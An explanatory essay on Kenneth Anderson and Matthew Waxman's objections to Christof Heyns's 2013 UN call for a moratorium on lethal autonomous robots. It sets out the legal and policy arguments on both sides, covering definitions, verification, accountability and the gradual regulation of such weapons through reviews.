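# Kenneth Anderson's response to the 2013 UN call for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots

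## What the UN report of April 2013 asked states to do

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. In his April 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns asked governments to suspend the testing, production and use of such weapons until they had agreed on rules for them. Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, responded a few weeks later in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short post on the national security blog Lawfare. They agreed that the weapons needed regulation but thought a moratorium was the wrong way to get it.

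A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert who investigates one human rights subject for the UN Human Rights Council and reports to it every year. The expert can visit countries, write to governments and make non-binding recommendations. Heyns, a professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria, investigated unlawful killing, work that had already led him to examine drones. In 2010 his predecessor, Philip Alston, had called for a group of experts to look at military robots. Mary Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*, described Heyns's study as the first in-depth review of the issue under UN auspices. Anderson taught at American University in Washington. Waxman taught at Columbia, after senior policy jobs at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council.

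### Which weapons he meant

Heyns called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. He used a common definition, essentially the one given above, and noted that the US Defense Department and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch both endorsed it.

Heyns classified weapons by how much people still do. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack, as with the drones of 2013. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and can override the weapon. With humans "out of the loop", nobody takes part in the attack once the weapon is active. Heyns had little trust in the middle category, because a machine may choose a target in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor cannot access, and leave no time for an override. He counted such weapons as LARs in effect, so a state could not escape his moratorium just by adding an override button.

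He also distinguished "autonomous" from "automatic" systems. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured, predictable setting. An autonomous system can work in an open and changing one, so its actions may be hard to predict. Autonomy in this sense did not imply free will, and people would still set the goals and switch the machine on.

Heyns wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but his own list of existing systems is hard to reconcile with that claim. The Phalanx gun on US Navy cruisers automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft. Israel's Harpy, which he called an autonomous weapon system, finds radar emitters and destroys them. Samsung's sentry robots in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas detect people with infrared sensors. Human operators controlled them, but they had an "automatic mode".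 Britain's Taranis, a prototype combat drone, could find an enemy by itself but needed permission from mission command to engage.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) said, as Heyns did, that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, though precursors did. Anderson and Waxman read the definition differently in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. They wrote that some such systems already existed and named Phalanx along with the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defenses, all of which people activate and can override. So people who shared a definition disagreed about whether any existing weapon met it. The difficulty of telling which weapons met the definition became one of the objections to the moratorium, because a government has to know which of its weapons belong to a class before it can suspend work on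 them.

### Why he was worried

Much of the report concerns the law of armed conflict, which UN documents usually call international humanitarian law. Two of that law's rules come up throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to their expected military advantage.

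Heyns doubted that robots could reliably follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. He thought existing sensors were not good enough, and that a machine would struggle to recognize that a soldier was wounded or in the middle of surrendering. Distinction would be even harder in guerrilla wars, where a person's behavior may be the only sign that they are a fighter. Proportionality depends on value judgments that change during a battle. Lawyers explain it with phrases like "common sense" and "good faith", and Heyns thought it was an open question whether programmers could ever translate those into code.

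Heyns accepted that robots might sometimes do better than soldiers. A frightened soldier who meets a stranger may shoot at once, while a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger does. A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. Heyns even suggested that if robots turned out to comply with the law better than people, armies could have a duty to use them.

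Heyns also asked who would be responsible for an unlawful killing, since a robot cannot be. He considered programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the weapon and political leaders, and found problems with each of the main candidates. The law holds commanders liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of the plan and did nothing, but a commander may not understand the software well enough for that test to work. Victims would have to sue manufacturers from abroad, often without money. He concluded that if nobody could be held responsible, the weapon should be considered unlawful for that reason alone. He also listed possible remedies, such as assigning responsibility in advance, or fitting the weapons with recorders and reviewing the footage after every lethal use.

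Robots could also make it easier to go to war. People do not want to die, lose relatives or kill, and Heyns saw these aversions as a real check on governments. If only machines were at risk, the public might stop paying attention. He considered the objection that the same argument would require states to give up smart bombs, which also spare the attacker's soldiers. He answered that reducing the risk to one side is different from removing it, and he was not sure that a conflict without that risk could still be called "war". Even if each conflict killed fewer people, more conflicts could mean more deaths overall.

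Heyns's last main reason would apply even if robots obeyed the law and saved lives on balance. He asked whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", and he meant enemy fighters as well as civilians. If it is, no level of technical competence can justify using them. In support he cited the Hague Convention's requirement that combatants be "commanded by a person", and the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that appeals to the principle of humanity. He also pointed out that soldiers sometimes show a mercy that the law does not demand, which machines built to meet the legal minimum would never do.

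He clearly leaned towards thinking it wrong, and wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality", but in his conclusions he described this view only as a "widespread concern". This helps explain why he asked for a moratorium. If he had treated the question as settled, a temporary suspension would have made little sense, and he would have had to join the groups demanding a preemptive ban, a permanent treaty prohibition adopted before a weapon is in general use.

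### Why he wanted a pause before the facts were in

Heyns treated the uncertainty as a reason to act. Citing David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he described a dilemma that applies to any technology that transforms the use of force. Before the weapon exists, little is known about its risks, so good controls are hard to design. Once it exists, armies have it and people with a stake in it can block controls. An arms race makes this dilemma worse.

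Forecasts add to the problem because governments that expect robots to fight future wars will invest in them, which may make the expectation come true. The governments able to build LARs said in 2013 that they did not envision using them. Heyns was not reassured, because aircraft and drones had both entered war as surveillance tools, when their owners ruled out using them to attack. He wanted moratoria to prevent steps that states might find hard to reverse.

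The argument is decent, and it does not depend on robots performing badly. But it leaves out the harm that waiting could do. Heyns himself had recorded the view that these weapons could save lives on all sides, so rejecting them might mean failing to protect life. If that view is right, a long pause might also leave some people unprotected.

### The terms of the moratorium

The central request is in paragraph 113, where Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on every state to declare its own moratorium. It would cover "at least" the testing, production and assembly of the weapons, as well as their transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. Each state would suspend its own activities, so no treaty had to come first. The moratoria would last until states had established an internationally agreed framework on the future of the weapons. Heyns set no end date and did not say what should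 happen if states never agreed.

The list includes testing but not research or development. Ten paragraphs earlier, Heyns had set out the activities that arms treaties typically restrict, and "research (basic or applied) and development" came just before testing. He had also called the freedom of scientific study a powerful disincentive to regulating research in this area. The omission therefore looks deliberate, though he never explained it. He did write "at least" before the list, so states were free to go further.

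The UN's official statement of 30 May described a different moratorium from the one in the report. The statement, which Benjamin Wittes (2013) reproduced in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, opens with a call for a pause in "development and deployment" and then leaves testing out of its list of activities to be suspended.

Heyns asked the Council to invite the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's chief human rights official, to convene a High Level Panel. Its members would come from law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. Within a year they would review the technology, assess whether existing law was adequate and propose a framework. Anderson and Waxman objected to this part of the plan as strongly as to the moratorium.

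Heyns also made some smaller requests of states. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The state conducts this review itself, in good faith, and need not publish the result. Heyns asked governments to disclose at least the procedure they follow. He also put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy LARs. They would need considerable proof that a specific use should be permitted in particular circumstances. Unlike a ban, this requirement would allow LARs to be deployed if the proof was sufficient.

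Heyns cited as a precedent Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems that the US Defense Department had issued on 21 November 2012. The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", and it set levels of official approval for developing and fielding different kinds of system. Anderson and Waxman (2017) later described its purposes as setting policy and reducing the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Heyns commended it as "a form of moratorium" on which others could build. In *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic similarly interpreted it as a general prohibition on use for five to ten years, with loopholes.

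Calling the directive a moratorium stretches the word. By Heyns's own account, it barred development and fielding unless officials followed certain procedures, which is closer to a licensing requirement than to a suspension. Anderson saw the directive as a rival to prohibition. Writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he compared it with the Human Rights Watch report, published within days of it, and called the two approaches "strongly incompatible, indeed opposite".

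### An argument already under way

Heyns knew Anderson and Waxman's work before they replied to him. *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman 2012) had argued that lethal autonomy would arrive in small steps. One of its examples was an armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city with snipers. At first the robot spots a weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next version it fires unless someone vetoes the shot. Then, because an enemy could jam or hack the link to the operator, the engineers cut the link and leave the robot to its own programming. No one in the example ever deliberately decides to take humans out of the loop. Anderson and Waxman concluded that states would never agree on what a treaty should prohibit.

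The same essay goes through four objections to autonomous weapons, which are also Heyns's four main reasons: that machines will never satisfy distinction and proportionality, that removing the human moral agent is wrong in itself, that nobody will be accountable, and that war will become easier to start. Like Heyns, Anderson and Waxman opposed waiting for the technology to arrive, which they called "short-sighted and mistaken" because designs become hard to change early on. But they wanted the United States to use the time to work out standards for its own weapons and then persuade others to adopt them.

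Heyns cited the essay in three footnotes. He used it as an example of the view that such weapons could make war more humane, and as a source on how much military and civilian robotics overlap. The third footnote cites its argument about smart bombs, which he said "does not withstand closer scrutiny". He had therefore answered that argument before Anderson responded to the report.

Heyns's report and their Hoover paper are both dated 9 April 2013, so neither discusses the other. The Hoover paper is a case against a ban treaty. Later that month, a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to press for such a ban, with a statement dated 23 April. Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, recorded that the UN put Heyns's report online on 26 April and that press coverage increased after an Associated Press story on 2 May.

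Anderson and Waxman replied next on Lawfare, between 4 May and about 11 May. Raffaela Wakeman (2013) did not list their post in the 4 May issue of *The Week That Was*, the blog's weekly digest, but listed it in the next issue. In the post, they credited Heyns with presenting the other side better than most advocates of a ban had. When he presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May, their objections had been public for about three weeks.

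## Why Anderson and Waxman rejected a moratorium

Anderson and Waxman's Lawfare post is only a few paragraphs long, with three sentences on the moratorium and three on the UN's role. Most of the reasoning behind those sentences is in their earlier Hoover paper, which was about a ban.

Anderson and Waxman wrote that Heyns shared many assumptions with the campaign for a ban. But their praise for his fairness, and for "recognizing spaces of uncertainty", limited the arguments they could use against him. In the Hoover paper, they had criticized people who are sure that no machine will ever be able to follow the laws of war, calling that "radical skepticism" unjustified. Heyns, however, thought robots might comply in some circumstances and fail in others. So in the post they relied on practical objections: governments would struggle to say which weapons the moratorium covered, the wrong states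 would join, the worst ones would cheat, and UN human rights officials should not lead the work.

### Where the moratorium would begin

Anderson and Waxman accepted that "autonomous" is easy to define in the abstract, but they thought it would be hard to decide whether a particular weapon was autonomous or "merely highly automated", given how people and machines work together in practice.

Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, returned to the armed scouting robot from their 2012 essay and added a stage to its development. With the new stage included as step 3, the design changes like this:

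1. The robot looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire.
2. The robot starts the attack itself, and the operator can only veto it.
3. The robot picks targets and fires without approval, but waits for authorization from higher up if it calculates that civilian harm could exceed a set level.
4. Engineers cut the communications link, and the robot depends on its own programming.

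Heyns's moratorium would clearly not cover the robot in step 1, since a person approves every shot. It would clearly cover the robot in step 4, and also the one in step 3, because that robot can kill without anyone's approval whenever its own estimate of civilian harm is low enough.

Step 2 may or may not fall under the moratorium, because Heyns counted a supervised weapon as a LAR if the supervisor had no real chance to override it. A robot is probably outside the moratorium if its operator watches only that robot and gets twenty seconds of clear video before each shot. The same robot, running the same software, becomes a LAR if the operator has to watch six robots and gets only two seconds.

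In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Anderson, Waxman and Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, wrote that whether a supervised weapon is autonomous in practice depends on its crew, their training, the quality of oversight and the conditions of battle. An official therefore could not classify such a weapon by examining only the machine.

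Heyns's list of activities to suspend includes testing, but an army has to test the robot with operators to learn whether they can use the veto in time. Simulators might replace some of this testing, but probably not all of it.

Heyns had already conceded much of the difficulty. He wrote that "bright lines are difficult to find" because robots develop gradually and the same machine can defuse a bomb or carry a gun. He also accepted that LARs might be harder to restrict than other weapons, since they combine technologies with many uses, and he reported that experts had made "strong arguments" for regulating how people use the weapons instead of regulating the technology. But unlike Anderson and Waxman, he thought the gradual pace made it essential to take stock early, because he worried about "technology creep", in which states slide into danger almost without noticing.

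A few months earlier, Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch had argued that people could draw a line. In *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Anderson and Waxman (2012) published his reply to their criticism of the group's report. Malinowski agreed that autonomy would probably advance in small steps, but he expected that people could still find a break point. He wrote that militaries understand the difference between a human making life-or-death decisions and a machine making them. That seems right for most of the scouting robot's history, but it doesn't help much with the veto stage, where the human and the machine each make part of the decision.

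Still, Anderson and Waxman overstated the problem of the blurry line around autonomy. Any cutoff on a gradual scale is somewhat arbitrary, but it can still be useful, as speed limits are. The Pentagon has to draw a similar line to apply its own directive, which distinguishes autonomous weapons from "semi-autonomous" ones that engage only targets a person has selected. The law that Anderson and Waxman wanted to rely on is also vague. In the Hoover paper, they described the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage as "apples and oranges", with "no accepted formula" to settle specific cases. If military lawyers can apply that standard, they can presumably apply an imprecise definition of autonomy.

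But a Pentagon lawyer can examine the software, read the training manual and question the crew, which a foreign government usually can't do. The blurry line therefore matters most when states need to check up on each other.

### Who would join and who would cheat

In the post, Anderson and Waxman predicted that a moratorium would attract the states with the least investment in autonomous weapons but not those with the most. A state that never planned to build such weapons gives up little by promising not to. In the Hoover paper, they expected limits on the technology to win "wide superficial acceptance" from some governments and campaigners but little support from likely developers. They added that some states might want the United States to go ahead, because they feared less scrupulous adversaries or benefited from American military power.

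The prediction is plausible, but participation by states without the weapons would still have some value. Heyns's proposed moratorium covered acquisition and transfer, so a country with no robotics industry that joined would be promising not to buy LARs. If enough such countries joined, manufacturers would have fewer customers. This would do little to restrain a major power that builds weapons for its own forces.

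Anderson and Waxman also predicted "defection by actors about whose conduct we should be especially worried". In the Hoover paper they connected this to the collective action problem, which affects arms control generally. Suppose two rival states would both prefer that neither has a weapon than that both do. Each would still gain an advantage by building it while the other held back, and would be worst off if it held back alone. Whatever the rival does, building looks like the better choice, so both build. Inspections can help, because holding back is much less risky when each state can see what the other is doing and knows that cheating would end the other's restraint.

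Autonomy is mostly in software, which is hard for inspectors to recognize. Anderson and Waxman said the compliance problem was especially serious for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Private companies are developing much of the relevant technology for products like self-driving cars and surgical robots, so finding a factory that makes sensors and navigation software wouldn't prove that a state is violating a moratorium. Even an inspector examining a finished weapon might learn little. As Anderson and colleagues pointed out, anyone who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to remove the override. An observer who didn't know how an army used the weapon would find the two versions "virtually indistinguishable".

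Malinowski answered the dual-use problem by pointing to blinding lasers, which states managed to ban even though the underlying technology also has acceptable civilian uses. But as Anderson and colleagues noted, the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A violation also leaves blinded soldiers as evidence, whereas a bullet wound looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. The laser ban shows that dual-use technology does not rule out a prohibition, but a prohibition on autonomy would be much harder to check.

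Cheating might also be easier than complying with the law. Anderson and Waxman wrote in the Hoover paper that "autonomous and unlawful is easy", while a lawful autonomous weapon for the hardest environments is difficult to build. They imagined someone, "maybe in China, maybe in Russia", selling a robot for city fighting that shoots at whoever is firing a weapon and ignores nearby civilians. Armies that faced such a machine might need highly autonomous defenses to respond in time, and they might not have them if they had obeyed a moratorium.

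In their 2012 essay, Anderson and Waxman had warned that the United States might face a useful weapon that it would not deploy itself because it considered the weapon illegal. Malinowski thought this kind of scenario supported his side. He called it "the classic argument" for proposing a prohibitive treaty, since a state that intends to hold back anyway would want its enemies to do the same. He also feared that dictators such as Syria's Bashar al-Assad would use robots against their own people, because robots, unlike soldiers, would never refuse an order.

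Anderson and Waxman replied that they did not share the "rosy assumption" that a ban would work. They noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention had not kept Assad from acquiring chemical weapons. They also doubted that it was what deterred him from using them, and gave more credit to American threats. Syria is not the best example, because it had not yet joined the convention and so had not defected from it. They conceded that the law probably served as a "background marker" that made it legitimate for other states to act against him, which is a real benefit of a prohibition even when the worst governments ignore it.

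The historical record in their own Hoover paper is also mixed. Prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded once those weapons proved useful, and Anderson and Waxman considered the landmine treaty an exception. But they acknowledged that the ban on poison gas had survived "with very considerable effectiveness" through the twentieth century.

Cheating is a problem for every rule of war, including the ones Anderson and Waxman favored. A government willing to break a moratorium is unlikely to let a legal review of its weapons stop it. The main difference is that existing law makes honest states give up only illegal weapons and attacks, while a moratorium would also make them give up autonomous weapons they could have used lawfully, perhaps including ones they needed against the cheaters. This is the best version of the defection argument, and its strength depends on how much a state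 would lose by pausing.

### How far a moratorium resembles a ban

Anderson and Waxman wrote that a moratorium has "many" of the difficulties of a permanent ban. It avoids several of a ban's difficulties, but they did not say which.

A moratorium doesn't require anyone to predict the distant future. A permanent ban is hard to justify if the weapons may one day protect civilians better than soldiers do, but a government that thinks this quite likely can still want a few years to work out the rules. The pause would delay any such benefit but need not prevent it.

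National moratoria also don't need a treaty. In the Hoover paper, Anderson and Waxman expected agreement on what counts as a prohibited weapon to be "unattainable", but under Heyns's plan each government could start at once with its own reading of his definition. One state might then suspend work on supervised weapons while another carried on with almost identical ones. That inconsistency is less of an obstacle than having no agreement at all.

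A state that saw a rival deploying LARs could also easily lift its own moratorium, since doing so would not break a treaty. It could have kept working on the technology in the meantime, because Heyns did not include research and development among the activities to be suspended. States that complied would therefore risk less than under the ban that Human Rights Watch wanted, which also covered development.

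On verification, however, Heyns's proposal looks worse than a ban by treaty, which can provide for inspections. Heyns wanted states to be open about how they review weapons and an international body to "monitor the situation", but he proposed no way to confirm that a state was observing the moratorium. A government could announce a moratorium, continue its work in secret, and face only embarrassment if caught.

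The length of the pause is another weakness, because Heyns did not say how many states had to agree on a framework before it could end. Governments that wanted a permanent ban could reject every framework that allowed any autonomous weapons, while those that wanted the weapons could resume work whenever they liked. The pause might then last indefinitely for states that took it seriously and end quickly for everyone else. A fixed, renewable term would have solved part of this problem.

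A moratorium is easier to join and leave than a ban, but Anderson and colleagues did little to separate the two proposals in their 2014 article. They quoted Heyns's call for a moratorium in a section on calls to prohibit the weapons, then gave objections that they applied to prohibition in general. Later they concluded that the world needed "neither a blanket ban on autonomous weapons nor a moratorium".

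The United States was Heyns's best counterexample to the prediction about which states would join a moratorium. It was a major potential producer of LARs, and it had restricted itself through Directive 3000.09 without a treaty and before Heyns had asked any state to do so. Before the Human Rights Council session, Human Rights Watch wrote to the American ambassador that Heyns was "in effect" recommending that other states take steps similar to those the United States had taken.

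The directive shows that a leading military power may accept some limits voluntarily, but not that it would accept a real suspension. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) wrote that the directive took increasing automation for granted as a legitimate aim of weapons design, "even to the point of 'autonomy' in some circumstances". In its letter, Human Rights Watch pointed out that the directive might expire after five years, that senior officials could waive it, and that self-restraint might be hard to sustain if other countries deployed the weapons. Human Rights Watch took this as a reason for global standards, but the last point is close to Anderson and Waxman's fear that one state's restraint would last only as long as its rivals held back. Washington may have found the directive acceptable because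 it was easy to waive or replace.

### Who should write the rules

Anderson and Waxman wrote that they "disagree strongly" with giving the UN, and especially the High Commissioner for Human Rights, a lead role in developing a global framework. They argued that the law of armed conflict already supplied the basic requirements, and that these would carry more weight in discussions among the states developing the technology.

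The argument combines a claim about the law with a claim about institutions. Someone could agree that existing law is a good starting point and still want a UN panel to study how it applies. Heyns wanted his proposed panel to assess whether existing law was adequate, so its members could have agreed with Anderson and Waxman. He also wanted the panel's advice, since states would still have to agree to any framework themselves. By 30 May, in an official statement that Wittes reproduced, he was inviting the High Commissioner to convene the panel alone or with other UN bodies.

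There is a good case for giving developers a large role. They know what their weapons can do, and much of that information is secret. They may share some of it with allies but are unlikely to share it with a human rights office. The officers and lawyers who authorize attacks also have to accept the rules, or the rules will have little effect in battle. Anderson and colleagues argued in 2014 that states would be unlikely to comply with an international instrument unless it largely recorded practices they had already converged on. On 30 May, several governments, including the United States, Britain and France, also expressed doubt that the Human Rights Council was the right place for the subject.

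Heyns had a good reason for involving human rights bodies anyway. According to UN Geneva's summary (2013), he told the Council that repressive governments could use LARs against domestic opponents, in law enforcement settings where only human rights law applies. His report mentions the suppression of demonstrations and "wars" on drugs. Even a robust law of armed conflict does not govern ordinary policing. The Lawfare post does not answer this point. Heyns told the Council that the debate also needed the UN's disarmament bodies.

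States without the weapons have their own reasons to object to rules made by developers. Heyns wrote that phrases like "riskless war" seem to assume that only the lives of people on the side with the technology count. He expected LARs to shift risk to the other side's fighters and civilians, at least at first, and in some cases to set robots against "people on foot". If the side with robots had no soldiers on the battlefield, its enemies might attack its civilians instead. He also expected the weapons to spread, possibly to armed groups that are less likely to follow any rules. On 30 May, Argentina, speaking for the Latin American and Caribbean states, warned of an arms race that could create a divide between states.

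If developers wrote the rules, the people most exposed to these weapons would have little say in them. Anderson and Waxman described their preferred process as "unapologetically state-centric", and they wanted the United States and its NATO and Asian allies to start it. They had also argued in the Hoover paper that shared norms would serve American interests, partly by making it diplomatically harder for adversaries to build unlawful systems. There is nothing wrong with that, but governments outside the group could reasonably suspect that the rules would suit the weapons its members already planned to build. Anderson and Waxman were themselves suspicious of other countries' motives, suggesting in 2017 that some had wanted international talks in order to slow the American lead.

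Anderson and Waxman's claim about legitimacy is also limited to the states leading in the technology. They said existing law would carry more force among those states, which is probably true, but they did not show that other countries would accept what those states decided. Other countries' acceptance will matter more as the weapons spread.

Although they opposed a moratorium, Anderson and Waxman in 2017 called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty under which states negotiate limits on particular weapons, the "logical forum" for the issue. They thought it might eventually produce a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. But they wanted the leading developers to work out common standards informally first, which meant that much of the content would be settled before states without the weapons had a say.

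## Gradual regulation as the alternative

In their Lawfare post, Anderson and Waxman summed up their alternative, arguing that governments should regulate their own weapons while working out shared interpretations of the law, and good practices, with each other. To support their claim that existing law was robust enough for this, they pointed to Schmitt and Thurnher, two professors at the US Naval War College. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher had gone through the law of armed conflict rule by rule and concluded that it would forbid some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of others, so a ban was unjustified. The rest of the plan is in the Hoover paper and the 2014 article with Reisner.

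### How the plan would work

Legal review would begin when engineers start designing a weapon. By the time a prototype is ready, the government has spent a lot of money and the design is hard to change. Anderson and Waxman feared that a review at that stage would only justify what the engineers had already built.

The lawyers would first examine the weapon itself. A weapon is illegal if nobody can aim it at a specific target, or if it causes needless suffering, as a warhead filled with glass that X-rays can't detect would. Anderson and colleagues added that its harmful effects must be controllable, which rules out biological weapons. A particular autonomous weapon might fail one of these tests, but none of them forbids a weapon just because a machine picks the target.

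The lawyers would then consider where the armed forces plan to use the weapon. They would need test results showing what its sensors and software can do in those conditions. They might approve it for undersea warfare but not for fighting in a town. Someone would also have to set the confidence threshold the machine must meet before it fires. Anderson and Waxman expected some of the most important discussions to be about such thresholds. Militaries already make similar choices when they write rules of engagement or estimate the civilian harm from a bombing raid.

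The government would publish its general policy, as the Pentagon did with Directive 3000.09, and occasionally explain the legal reasoning behind its decisions. It would keep test results from the public but share them with allies so they could develop common standards. Advocacy groups would press governments to be open about how they conduct reviews.

Legal experts could then help states agree on what the law requires. The model was the *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide to how international law applies to cyber warfare. A NATO-accredited research center commissioned it from an international group of experts, and Schmitt edited it. The manual does not bind states, but such a process can build consensus or show where governments disagree. Anderson and Waxman also suggested, "more speculatively", that American standards might one day become the basis for export controls, with the United States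 leading other producers in deciding which weapons were acceptable to sell.

In 2014, Anderson and colleagues organized the plan into three levels, which they wanted to advance in parallel:

- **International:** States would probably need some kind of agreement eventually. At a minimum, it would confirm that existing law applies and that states must review these weapons. It could also set out what commanders need to know before deploying one, or require a kill switch or a minimum standard of sensors. It might be a treaty, or a manual like the Tallinn one with more involvement by governments.
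- **National:** Each country would write its own rules on the same subjects. Many details would stay secret, but it would publish the general policy.
- **Industry and armed forces:** Companies would need guidance on what they may build, and militaries would need operating procedures and rules of engagement. Both would advise the governments writing the rules, since they often understand the technical problems best.

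### An example of a weapons review

Anderson and Waxman thought some autonomous weapons could be lawful without being able to weigh civilian lives against military gains. They expected responsible states to start with simple, strict rules. For example, a weapon might be unable to fire without an operator's approval if it detects any human within a set radius of its target.

Suppose a navy wants a gun with this rule to shoot down incoming missiles. The gun can be aimed, its shells cause no unusual injuries, and people are rarely near a missile over the open sea. The reviewer would probably worry most about airliners, because the gun's sensors might not detect the people inside one. Schmitt and Thurnher recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The reviewer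 might therefore require the gun to fire only at objects whose speed and altitude fit a missile and not an airliner. If the gun passed realistic tests, the reviewer could approve it for use at sea.

Suppose an army wants to use the same gun against vehicles in a city. On a busy street it would keep detecting people and hardly ever fire, which is safe but not very useful. A street that looks empty because everyone is indoors is more dangerous, because the rule protects only people the sensors can detect, and shells can go through walls. A reviewer could reasonably refuse to approve the gun for this job, even though its hardware and software haven't changed.

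Schmitt and Thurnher make the same distinction with Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles were inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully fire them at troops in the open desert. It could not lawfully fire them at cities, even though the cities contained military targets. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers may be lawful where there are no civilians, provided it can't move into an area where there are some. If its designers intended it for cities, it would be unlawful in itself.

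But a review mainly assesses a weapon's intended use. Schmitt and Thurnher note that it generally doesn't cover proportionality, because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. If a captain switched on the naval gun in a crowded harbor, the earlier review would not prevent it, and the captain would be responsible.

### Answers to the four objections

The Hoover paper also answers the four objections that Heyns shared with campaigners for a ban.

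Anderson and Waxman accepted that machines might never match a human soldier's judgment in applying the law. But research on the problem was only a couple of decades old, and they thought it was too early to rule out success. Schmitt and Thurnher described one way a machine might handle proportionality. People would decide in advance how much civilian harm a type of target could justify, such as one civilian death for an enemy tank during intense fighting, and the machine would hold fire if its estimate exceeded that limit. Commanders would have to update the limit, because destroying a headquarters matters less when the enemy is already close to defeat. The longer the weapon operates without an update, the harder it is to defend the decision to use it.

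Such a limit is crude, but the law requires soldiers to make reasonable decisions, not perfect ones. Reviews that approve weapons only for particular settings also fit Heyns's view that machines might comply with the law in some situations but not in others.

Schmitt and Thurnher argued that people would still be accountable for programming the weapon and sending it into battle. An operator who uses a weapon in a crowded area, knowing that it can't recognize civilians, commits a war crime. This argument covers reckless operators, but not a weapon that passes its tests, is used where it should be and then kills a family for reasons nobody can work out. Anderson and colleagues conceded that a system's behavior may sometimes be impossible to predict or to reconstruct afterwards.

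For such cases, Anderson and Waxman relied more on state responsibility than on prosecuting individuals. They thought the law protected people best when it bound a whole side in a war, through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. They didn't want to give up machines that might reduce harm just to ensure there was always a human to blame. Heyns also suggested emphasizing state responsibility more, except when armed groups use the weapons. Their positions are fairly close here, but Anderson and Waxman did not explain how a victim's family would get compensation from a foreign government that denied wrongdoing.

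They responded on moral grounds to the fear that robots would make war easier to start, arguing that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to restrain political leaders would amount to treating those people as hostages. They also pointed out that force is sometimes needed to stop aggression or atrocities. Heyns had already rejected their related argument about smart bombs.

The hostage argument is strong for people caught in a war that would happen anyway. But Heyns also worried about people who would die in wars that would not otherwise have started. Neither side estimated how many such wars there might be, and a weapons review would not help, because the reviewer examines the weapon and not how it tempts politicians to go to war.

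### Whether machines may kill at all

The last objection is that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill someone. Anderson and Waxman found this hard to answer because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not accept". They proposed instead the principle that any weapon must be able to meet the requirements of the law of war, whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

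They defended this view again in 2014. In their article with Reisner, they argued that rules should be "scrupulously neutral as between human or machine". In *Readings*, a short post introducing the article, Anderson and Waxman (2014) described a growing debate about whether the law should consider only ends, such as reducing civilian harm, or should also favor human decision-makers. They wanted it to consider only ends, so they rejected even the requirement of "meaningful human control" over weapons, which many people regard as common sense.

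They also predicted in the Hoover paper that people who come to trust driverless cars and surgical robots will expect similar machines in war, and might even think it immoral not to use them. But as Heyns pointed out, a surgical robot doesn't decide to kill anyone. Even if the public did change its mind, that wouldn't show the new opinion was correct.

Heyns called the question of whether machines should decide to kill people "an overriding consideration", and it is the decisive disagreement between the two sides. Schmitt and Thurnher use a case like an autonomous weapon attacking a column of enemy tanks in an empty desert as an example of lawful use, because there are no civilians to hit. But the tanks have soldiers inside, and Heyns's question covers enemy fighters too. If machines must never decide to kill people, the attack is wrong even if every shot hits a tank. A weapons review could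 not fix this, because the weapon would be doing what its designers intended. The naval gun that only shoots down missiles would cause much less difficulty, since it isn't choosing to kill anyone.

If machine killing is not wrong in itself, people can weigh the other three objections against the lives that the weapons might save. Those objections are serious, and they concern how well the weapons work, who is held responsible for mistakes and how often governments go to war. Anderson and Waxman gave reasons to doubt the moral principle against machine killing, but they did not refute it.

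Accepting the principle might also lead to more deaths. Anderson and Waxman warned that autonomous weapons "could in the long run be more discriminating" than the alternatives, and that a ban on development would prevent anyone from finding out. They said that supporters of a ban should take responsibility for that risk. Schmitt and Thurnher explained how a ban could lead to this harm. The law requires an attacker to choose the available weapon that endangers civilians least, if it would work as well and using it is feasible. If a treaty had banned that weapon because it was autonomous, the attacker could lawfully use a more harmful one.

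That is a loss if such weapons turn out to be better, but nobody had shown by 2013 that they would be. Heyns's principle also does not depend on whether they are better.

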